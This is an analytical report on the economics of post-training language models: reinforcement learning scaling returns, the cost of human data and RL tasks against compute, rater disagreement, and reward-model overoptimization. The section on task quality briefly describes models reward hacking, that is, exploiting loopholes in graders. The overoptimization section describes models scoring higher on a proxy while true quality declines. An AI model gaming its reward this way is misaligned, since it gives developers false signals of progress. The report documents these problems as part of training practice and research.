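Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that when a model can already do a task by thinking longer, doing so is often cheaper than more training. But it considers the data too thin to support the 10,000-fold estimate, because the slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's paper does reproduce a version of the o1 chart with the relative amounts marked, which weakens the objection about the axis. Epoch AI's stronger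 objection is that the slope depends on the training method. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it cost so little, and Epoch AI thinks better algorithms and tasks have probably made it considerably more efficient since.

The reply also disputes that longer outputs are a lasting burden. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate large ones. Cheaper inference lowers the cost of reinforcement learning, because generating rollouts is itself inference, but it doesn't show that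 reinforcement learning has better returns than Ord thinks.

### What controlled experiments found

Khatri and colleagues provide better evidence on returns than launch charts can. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, measured how often the model solved them as training went on, and fitted this curve:

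R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C chip-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61%. Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts at 25%, C_mid is 5,000 chip-hours and B is 2. At 5,000 chip-hours the pass rate is 43%, and the next three doublings of compute add 10.8, 5.1 and 1.6 points. Near the middle, the curve looks like the straight lines in OpenAI's charts, which Ord takes to be the central part of a larger S-curve. Further up, each doubling adds much less than a straight line would predict.

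When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 chip-hours.

The ScaleRL study also found that the performance ceiling can move. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in an early comparison, but made little difference in the finished recipe. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. Many other choices only changed how quickly the model reached its ceiling. Epoch AI cites the study because ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of DeepSeek's GRPO.

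The evidence supports both Epoch AI's claim that better methods get more from the same compute and Ord's claim that a given setup has diminishing returns. But the plateau is specific to one model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues scaled compute by going over the same problems repeatedly, and a pass rate can't exceed 100% in any case. A developer that keeps adding harder problems starts a new curve each time, so it may never reach the plateau. The experiments also covered only mathematics and some programming, where a test could check every answer.

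The most important result for the balance between the two stages is that larger models gain more from reinforcement learning. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, it outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its ceiling was much higher. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model also learned much faster than smaller ones and ended up much better. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size for reinforcement learning follows a predictable power law in the compute available. Money spent on a larger base model therefore makes later post-training more productive, which is a reason not to let pre-training fall too far behind.

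### How a developer should split the budget

Ord's figures might seem to imply that developers should stop spending on reinforcement learning, but they don't. Suppose each tenfold increase in pre-training adds a points to a model's score, each tenfold increase in post-training adds b points, and neither affects the other. For a fixed budget, the score is highest when

post-training's share = b / (a + b)

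If each tenfold increase in spending on a stage adds a fixed improvement, the best split is the one where the last dollar buys the same improvement in both stages, whatever the size of the budget. On Ord's figures, two tenfold increases in pre-training are worth six in reinforcement learning, so each one in reinforcement learning is worth a third as much, and the best share for post-training is 25%. That is far above the old 1%, but still a minority. Post-training should get most of the budget only if a tenfold increase in it is worth more than a tenfold increase in pre-training.

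The two leading companies seem to think it is. SemiAnalysis projects that in late 2026 post-training will take up 89% of their combined pre-training and post-training compute, which would be the best split if b were about eight times a. The projection probably includes experiments, so it isn't a clean test. One explanation is that a and b depend on what a developer wants the model to do. A model can learn a lot of history from internet text but little about working through a software repair over hundreds of steps. For skills like that, a is small however much text the developer buys.

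The formula leaves out the effect of a larger base model on reinforcement learning, and that effect favours pre-training. It also assumes that b stays constant, but on Khatri and colleagues' curve b shrinks towards zero as a model learns to solve its training problems.

### Longer tasks, reused bases and Kimi K3

Longer tasks raise post-training's share of spending because every attempt uses more tokens. Post-training the same base model several times also raises it. If pre-training costs 100 units and each round of post-training costs 40, post-training accounts for 29% of the cost of the first model and, after three rounds on the same base, 55% of the cost of the whole family. OpenAI's reuse of GPT-4o as a base is the best-known example. Kourabi and Patel point out that developers can also reuse the environments they buy.

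The supply of new tasks is a harder constraint. Developers could draw on the whole internet for pre-training, but they have to construct most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, an automatically built collection of software tasks, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and ended up with 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5%. Epoch AI suggests that the time it takes to build environments is one reason post-training compute hasn't grown even faster.

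Moonshot has argued for growing the base model again. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 104 billion for each token, up from 1.04 trillion and 32.6 billion in Kimi K2. As *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises Moonshot's reasoning, open-model developers had made rapid progress on reinforcement learning while their base models stayed at around a trillion parameters. If they all apply similar post-training to similar bases, their models will be much alike, and the best closed models will pull further ahead.

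K3 beat the other open models in Moonshot's tests but trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of K3's improvement came from the larger base, because Moonshot changed a lot at once. It improved the architecture and training data, which it estimates made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. It also did a great deal of post-training, using nine specialist teachers, and created 51.2 million simulated computers for training and evaluation.

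A larger base model doesn't automatically reduce post-training's share, either. K3 uses about 3.2 times as many parameters per token as K2, so each token takes about 3.2 times as much compute in both pre-training and rollouts. Post-training's share falls only if the developer also pre-trains on more text relative to the number of rollout tokens, or if the larger model needs fewer rollouts.

Moonshot then went back to post-training and built Kimi K3.1 Pro from K3. On *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3 at the same size. Across the nine open models in the test, scores also rose with the total number of parameters, with a correlation of 0.82. We would expect this on a test of knowledge, but the models differ in many other ways, so size may not be the whole cause.

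### When each outcome follows

Post-training will stay ahead of pre-training if models can learn the most valuable skills only by attempting long tasks, and if developers can produce new tasks as fast as models master the old ones. Both conditions are necessary. Without new tasks, extra compute improves a model very little, however valuable the skill.

Pre-training will regain the larger share if reinforcement learning tasks run short first, or if spending on a larger base model improves results more than spending the same money on reinforcement learning. Developers that want their models to be good at things they never trained them for have another reason to spend on pre-training. A return to pre-training would also require enough good text, and Epoch AI lists a shortage of it among the possible limits on further scaling.

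The lead could also alternate between pre-training and post-training. Moonshot built a larger base and then began post-training it again, and other developers may settle into the same cycle. Post-training's share would drop with each new base and climb until the next one. Whether all the rounds of post-training on a base together cost more than the base itself would depend mostly on how long the developer waits before replacing it.

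## What does human data cost, and is it more than the compute?

Human data can cost more than the compute for a single training run, but at the leading developers it costs far less than R&D compute as a whole. In published comparisons, the cost of human data ranges from about a twentieth of the cost of compute to 167 times as much, mainly because the comparisons include different amounts of compute. A few years ago developers mostly paid people to judge a model's answers, and now they pay experts to design whole tasks.

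### From preference labels to tasks with graders

In his Interconnects post on the state of post-training, Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at about $5 to $20 (an AI label costs less than a cent). Meta used 1.4 million preference pairs for Llama 2, which would have cost $7 million to $28 million at those prices. Lambert guessed that all of Llama 2's post-training cost $10–20 million, so Meta probably paid near the low end of the $5 to $20 range per label.

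Reinforcement learning with automatic graders takes more elaborate preparation. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for Epoch AI, give the example of an imitation of the Bloomberg terminal, which financial professionals use to look up market data. The model has to find the five-year growth rate of each company on a list. People have to build the terminal, fill it with plausible data, write a request with only one right answer, work out that answer and specify how the grader should check it. According to Kourabi and Patel, software engineers usually build the environment, while doctors, lawyers or finance professionals create the tasks on contracts that typically last at least three months.

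Scale AI, for years one of the largest data contractors, said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). By January 2026, more than 35 startups had emerged to sell environments, and older labelling companies such as Surge AI and Turing had begun selling them too.

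Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. The environment is often a separate expense. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complicated product like Slack at about $300,000. But one environment can support hundreds of tasks. If it is used for 300, the website adds about $67 to the price of each task, and the Slack copy adds about $1,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, according to Kourabi and Patel.

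Developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights, which stop rivals from training on the same material. This premium may explain part of the spread in task prices. Contracts often cost six or seven figures a quarter. At $1,000 a task, a $400,000 contract buys 400 tasks. DeepSeek extracted 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for V3.2. Buying that many at $1,000 each would have cost almost $25 million.

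### What the labelling companies earn

Mercor, a three-year-old company that hires professionals to train and test models, has the best-documented revenue for 2026. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of this, or $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

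Other figures for Mercor are much larger. The research firm Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue reached $3 billion at the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue is what a company would take in over a year if sales continued at their latest rate. For a company growing this fast, it can be far more than customers have paid. Mercor's revenue for 2025 was about $360 million, less than half its annualised figure at the end of that year.

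Contractors receive about two thirds of Mercor's revenue, according to a Chinese summary of the same financial documents (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Mercor's chief executive says the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Some of what developers pay for human data therefore goes to compute.

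The latest figures for Surge AI and Scale AI are older and less consistent. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) reports that Surge had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2025, but Kourabi and Patel thought its annualised revenue was closer to $1 billion in January 2026. Bloomberg reported that Scale's 2024 revenue was about $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel say it was more than $1.4 billion.

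Scale expected its revenue to reach $2 billion in 2025, but that June Meta invested $14.3 billion in the company. Several other developers then mostly stopped buying from Scale, to keep Meta from seeing what data they wanted. Scale has since turned towards selling AI applications to businesses. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the applications business was on track to overtake the data business within 18 months. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that supplies the leading AI developers.

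These revenues exclude the work that developers do themselves. OpenAI is building its own human data team to avoid paying the vendors' margins, and xAI has hired its own AI tutors since it launched. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta has drafted engineers from the 6,500-person unit to label data. Their salaries count as staff costs in any ordinary breakdown of spending.

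### Did labelling cost three times as much as compute?

The best-known estimate comes from Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They compared the total 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total compute cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Grok 2. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the compute total.

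The vendor revenues include payments from customers whose spending on compute may not be in the compute total. Google and Microsoft were among Surge's main customers in 2024, according to Sacra's *Surge AI*, but neither company made any of the models that Zhu and Kang name. Customers also bought data for testing models and for models they released later or never released. These purchases raise the total for human data, while leaving out in-house labelling lowers it. The errors could partly cancel out, but nobody has published the purchasing figures needed to check.

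The choice of compute matters more. Zhu and Kang count only the marginal cost of the final training runs, as their footnotes explain, and leave out the research that came before them. The people who sold the data were supplying the whole development effort, so it makes more sense to compare their revenue with all R&D compute. If f is the share of R&D compute spending that goes to final runs, then

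human data / R&D compute = f × (human data / final-run compute)

Denain and Wu put final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If the share was similar at the other developers, labelling cost about 30% as much as R&D compute. Labelling would have cost more than R&D compute only if final runs took over 32% of that spending, and the highest share Denain and Wu found at any company was 22.6%, at MiniMax.

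A comparison in dollars gives a similar result. Bloomberg's revenue figure for Scale and Sacra's annualised estimates for Surge ($1.2 billion) and Mercor ($35 million) total about $2.1 billion for 2024. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year. Even with the higher estimate for Scale, the three companies' revenue from all their customers was only about half that amount.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor and don't expect it to continue. But total spending can't have grown 88-fold. If the industry's revenue was $2.1 billion in 2024, that growth would put its 2023 revenue at only $24 million, about what Meta might have spent on preference labels for Llama 2 alone. Mercor was also far too small in 2024 to affect the total much.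 The figure may be an average of the companies' growth rates, which would give a tiny, fast-growing company as much weight as a large one.

### Two small training runs

Zhu and Kang support their estimate with two models whose developers published more detail. Training the reasoning model MiniMax-M1 with reinforcement learning took about $500,000 of compute and about 140,000 samples. MiniMax didn't say what the samples cost, so Zhu and Kang assume $100 each, for a total of $14 million, or 28 times the compute cost. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, took $360 of compute and 600 annotated examples. At $100 each, the examples would cost $60,000, or 167 times the compute cost.

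The $100 price is an assumption about what a person would charge, so it doesn't apply to samples that MiniMax generated with another model or took from existing collections of problems with known answers. Zhu and Kang point out that even at a tenth of that price, the data would cost about 3 times as much as the compute for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 a sample for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. Both are below Lambert's price for a single preference label, so if people did produce the samples, the data almost certainly cost more than the compute.

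This conclusion is sound for small reinforcement learning runs, but it is weak evidence about the cost of developing a model. The $360 excludes the cost of pre-training SkyRL-SQL's base model. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the period Denain and Wu examined, about ten times the assumed cost of M1's data.

### Anthropic's billion dollars

Barber and Denain conclude the opposite of Zhu and Kang. They cite The Information's September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year, and compare that figure with OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending of around $19 billion in 2026. The environments would cost about 5% as much as the compute.

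The two estimates are compatible because Zhu and Kang divide by the cost of final runs, while Barber and Denain divide by all R&D compute. The numerators differ too, since Anthropic's billion covers only environments and was a plan under discussion. Barber and Denain also compare Anthropic's data spending with OpenAI's compute spending. They acknowledge that Anthropic is smaller, but expect its compute spending to far exceed its spending on environments as well.

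Anthropic's own accounts support them. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to R&D, so R&D compute cost at least $4.5 billion. If Anthropic spent the $1 billion it discussed for environments evenly over the year, environments cost $500 million in those six months, or at most 11% of the cost of R&D compute.

| Comparison | Human data | Compute | Human data divided by compute |
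|---|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-SQL | $60,000, at an assumed price | $360 for one reinforcement learning run | 167 |
| MiniMax-M1 | $14 million, at an assumed price | $500,000 for one reinforcement learning run | 28 |
| Labelling companies and leading models, 2024 | Revenue from all customers | Final training runs | 3.1 |
| Scale, Surge and Mercor against OpenAI, 2024 | $2.1 billion from all customers | $5 billion of R&D compute | 0.42 |
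| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $500 million for environments, if it followed the plan | At least $4.5 billion of R&D compute | At most 0.11 |
| Anthropic's environments against OpenAI's compute | $1 billion under discussion | $19 billion of R&D compute projected for 2026 | 0.05 |

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) make a claim that sounds like Zhu and Kang's, but theirs is about pre-training text, which developers mostly collect for free. They estimated that paying people to write the training text of 64 models from scratch, at 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Because they are arguing about what developers ought to pay, their estimate doesn't belong in a comparison of actual spending.

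### Why expensive compute can justify expensive tasks

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) ask how much a developer should pay for each reinforcement learning task, given the cost of training on it. They work at Mechanize, a startup that sells these tasks to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

They start from the $15 that xAI charged for a million output tokens from Grok 4. A chip that is generating rollouts can't serve paying customers at the same time, so they treat this price as the cost of the compute. In August 2025, a rollout on a demanding task used about 100,000 tokens in their experience, and Epoch AI had found that length was growing about fivefold a year. They therefore expected 500,000 tokens a year later. If each task gets 64 rollouts, the cost of using it in one training run is

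500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Developers reuse tasks in experiments and later models. If each task is used five times, its lifetime compute cost is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues conclude that saving money by paying only $100 for a task would make little sense, because a poor task wastes the compute. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

Some made-up numbers show why the argument works. Suppose 40% of $100 tasks turn out to be usable, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks. The cost of each usable task is

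(price of the task + compute spent on it) / fraction of tasks that are usable

With $2,400 of compute per task, this comes to $6,250 for the cheap tasks and about $3,800 for the expensive ones. With $50 of compute, it comes to $375 and about $1,170. The expensive tasks are better value once compute exceeds $620 per task.

Whether a developer is above that point depends on the inputs, and Mechanize's are on the high side. xAI's price includes any profit it makes and overstates the cost of chips that would otherwise sit idle. NVIDIA used 16 rollouts per task for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which would reduce the lifetime cost from $2,400 to $600. NVIDIA also limited each rollout to 48,000 tokens at first. At that length and the same token price, five uses would cost about $58. A developer can also throw out a bad task after its first use, before paying for the other four.

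Erdil and colleagues go further and predict that spending on tasks and compute will rise in proportion. This would follow only if the return per dollar stayed the same as tasks got better and more expensive, and they offer no data on that. The prices that Barber and Denain heard about mostly topped out at $2,000, a little below the prediction. Even by Mechanize's own estimate of compute, an ordinary task costs less ($200 to $2,000) than training on it ($2,400).

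### Why more money does not quickly buy more good tasks

Good tasks are valuable, but several of Barber and Denain's interviewees describe a shortage of the good management needed to produce more of them. There is no obvious shortage of people to write them, as Foody puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts. One founder of an environment company said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another said that the only thing holding back the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality.

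Supervisors have to keep contractors motivated and make sure they aren't using a language model to do the work. Good supervisors are hard to find. A good task writer needs to know the subject and have a feel for what current models can and can't do. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies suggested that a heavy user of Claude Code might be better at this than an AI researcher. Environments have quality problems too. A researcher at an AI developer complained that many vendors use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

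The most important check is for reward hacking, because the people who write a grader often don't foresee how a model could exploit it. They have to let a model attempt the task, read what it did, close any loophole it found and try again. One founder said this takes many iterations. Paying for more task writers doesn't remove any of these steps, and it gives reviewers more to check.

Setting the difficulty takes work too. Because GRPO learns only from differences between attempts, a task is useless while the model always fails or always succeeds. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

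1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A task with a 2% pass rate has a 28% chance of being solved at least once in 16 attempts, and a 73% chance in 64. A developer using small groups would therefore usually get nothing from such a task. By Mechanize's figures, 64 attempts cost $480, so finding out whether a task is too hard can cost as much as a cheap task itself.

If the model fails every attempt, the task may be good but still too hard for it, or a mistake in the instructions or the grader may make the task impossible. A vendor can check by paying a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested including some of these very hard tasks because they become useful as the model improves. Easier tasks stop being useful as that happens, and a developer might discard one when its pass rate reaches about 70%.

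## Why does buying more human feedback stop improving a model?

Extra preference labels bring diminishing returns even when the people giving them are perfectly able to judge the answers. Competent raters often disagree. As a model improves, its answers also become harder to tell apart, so each comparison reveals less. And a reward model never reproduces people's judgment exactly, so a developer that trains a model too hard against one ends up with worse answers. (Errors that raters can't see are a separate problem.)

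### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two answers at random. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure of about 63% at Anthropic, but this is agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers. Anthropic assessed its crowdworkers mainly on how well they conversed with the model, and didn't filter them by agreement.

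Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than non-experts do. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations. They spent over an hour on the average comparison and agreed 71% of the time. Agreement depends heavily on how hard the cases are. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject-matter experts gave the same label to 93% of the texts on which language models mostly agreed, but to only 60% of the texts on which the models were split.

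Whether more labels help depends on why people disagree. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that every rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate would then mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time. More labels fix careless errors like these fairly cheaply. A majority vote of three such raters would be right 93% of the time, and a vote of five 97%. But suppose raters disagree because 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones. A thousand raters would still split about 60–40, and training on their majority vote would only teach the model to please the larger group.

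Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined which kind of disagreement is more common. In two datasets with several raters per pair, raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth. Only 14% and 24% involved errors in an answer. In a typical case, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one model replied in 356 words and the other in 53.

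Taste therefore matters a great deal, but this analysis probably understates random inconsistency, because Zhang and colleagues left out pairs on which every rater was indifferent or had only a slight preference, and people are least consistent about slight preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample was small, though, and the researchers who re-rated answers to scientific questions for *SciArena* (2025) stayed consistent after at least two weeks.

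Other differences between raters are persistent. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to identify which of four annotators had written a label and a short explanation for it. It was right 57% of the time from one annotation and 96% from the average of fifty, compared with 25% for guessing. It identified them partly by writing style, but the annotators also used the labels in different proportions. They were judging whether one sentence follows from another, which leaves less room for taste than rating most chatbot conversations.

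Developers can raise agreement between annotators by discarding labels. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset, the developers collected up to five ratings of each answer, kept the three closest, and removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 for a later dataset that used specialist annotators. Its developers also kept only the three closest labels, and they dropped pairs on which even those differed widely, so the high kappa is partly a result of the filtering. Filters like these remove careless work, but they also remove unusual tastes and questions on which people really disagree.

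### Why labels reveal less about better models

Meta's raters found it harder to choose between answers as Llama 2 improved. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches of preference labels on answers from successive versions of the model. Over time, the raters marked far more pairs as negligibly different or too close to call, and fewer as significantly different, because they were more often choosing between two good answers.

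A close choice takes many more labels to settle. The number of comparisons a developer needs to detect a preference is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

Here δ is the margin, or how far the true preference is from an even split, so a 60–40 preference has a margin of 0.1. Setting z₁ to 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of finding a preference when there is none, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that exists. A 60–40 preference then takes about 200 comparisons and a 52–48 preference about 4,900, because dividing the margin by 5 multiplies the number of comparisons by 25.

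The table also gives the difference in reward-model scores that corresponds to each preference under the sigmoid formula. The costs assume $10 per label, within Lambert's range.

| True preference | Difference in reward scores | Comparisons needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82–18 | 1.5 | 19 | $190 |
| 60–40 | 0.41 | 196 | $2,000 |
| 55–45 | 0.20 | 785 | $7,900 |
| 52–48 | 0.08 | 4,900 | $49,000 |
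| 51–49 | 0.04 | 19,600 | $196,000 |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applied the same formula to real comparisons between models. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts. Lee discarded ties, measured the margin between each pair of models, and calculated how many judgments would give a 90% chance of detecting it. Lee also repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from the votes to see how often each size revealed the difference.

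Of 34 Arena pairs with at least 200 votes, six had a margin of 10 percentage points or less. The median margin among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 judgments to detect. Lee also proves that when the differences are spread over many kinds of prompt, no way of choosing prompts does substantially better than sampling them in proportion. Selecting prompts helps only if a few kinds account for most of the difference.

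Near-ties are less common in the study's data than Lee suggests. The median Arena pair had a margin of 32 points, which takes only 26 judgments to detect. The median on MT-Bench, which uses fixed prompts, was slightly smaller, at 28.5 points, although Lee concludes that fixed prompts produce larger margins. The evidence that fixed prompts reduce noise is stronger, because results for the same pairs of models varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. But Arena compares models of very different quality, so a company comparing this week's version of a model with last week's is much more likely to face a near-tie.

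These numbers are for comparisons between models. Training a reward model is slightly different because it doesn't require determining which response is better in any single pair. The reward model learns patterns across thousands of pairs. But a pattern that only shifts people's choices from 50–50 to 52–48 also takes many labels to learn.

Some labels also go out of date. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, among both returning and new voters. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Correcting for the change in votes on other unchanged models removed most of the drift. In 2024, voters who picked a winner still chose the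 stronger model as often as before. Developers can therefore keep using old labels about which of two answers is better, but should be wary of old labels about whether an answer is good enough.

### How a model outruns its reward model

If a developer keeps training a language model against a reward model, the answers eventually get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Using human labellers would have been very expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

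They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true quality R, as scored by the gold model, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the initial improvement, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it out. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a / (2b), where R is a² / (4b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or choosing from about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and quality returns to its starting level when the model has moved about 2.7 times as far. The small reward model's scores keep rising past the peak, so a developer watching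 only those scores wouldn't notice the decline.

Random noise in the reward model would make the true gains smaller than the scores suggest, but under ordinary assumptions it wouldn't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the labelled pairs. For example, if longer answers were usually better in those pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops being useful.

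Larger reward models reduced b, which by these formulas makes the peak higher and moves it further out. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times didn't change true quality, whereas training once on four times as many labels improved it substantially. The KL penalty, a standard part of RLHF, had the same effect as stopping early in these experiments. It didn't raise the quality the model reached at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

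Training without a separate reward model has the same problem. Methods such as DPO train the language model directly on preference labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods well. The study used GPT-4's judgments of the answers as a proxy for their true quality.

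Gao and colleagues didn't find a neat formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best attainable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

This result comes from treating training as a search for the best of many possible answers, whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of 100 random draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is only about 3.2 above. Developers use comparisons to identify the best answers, so finding a much better one takes an enormous number of comparisons. The formula also implies that the distance a developer lets the model move from its starting point should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels.

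The researchers tested the formula using labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people, and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of those labels. For the smallest model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57% for a straight line. The plain logarithm did almost as well, so the evidence for strongly diminishing returns is better than the evidence for this exact curve. Returns diminished similarly when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

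On the fitted curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 labels gives about 89% as much improvement as going from 3,000 to 30,000. At $10 a label, the larger step costs $2.7 million and the smaller one $270,000.

Both this experiment and the 2022 one measured quality with another model, so the results could differ with people's real preferences. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model instead of training one against their reward models. Their proof assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to label without knowing anything about the quality of the answers, so it doesn't rule out better returns for a developer that keeps collecting labels on an improving model.

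### What better labelling can fix

Better instructions reduce disagreement about what the question means. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a project that gave labellers detailed instructions, training and regular feedback. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%), so better instructions would probably not have helped much more. A developer can also settle a question of taste by telling raters to prefer shorter answers, but this makes the raters more consistent without changing what users like.

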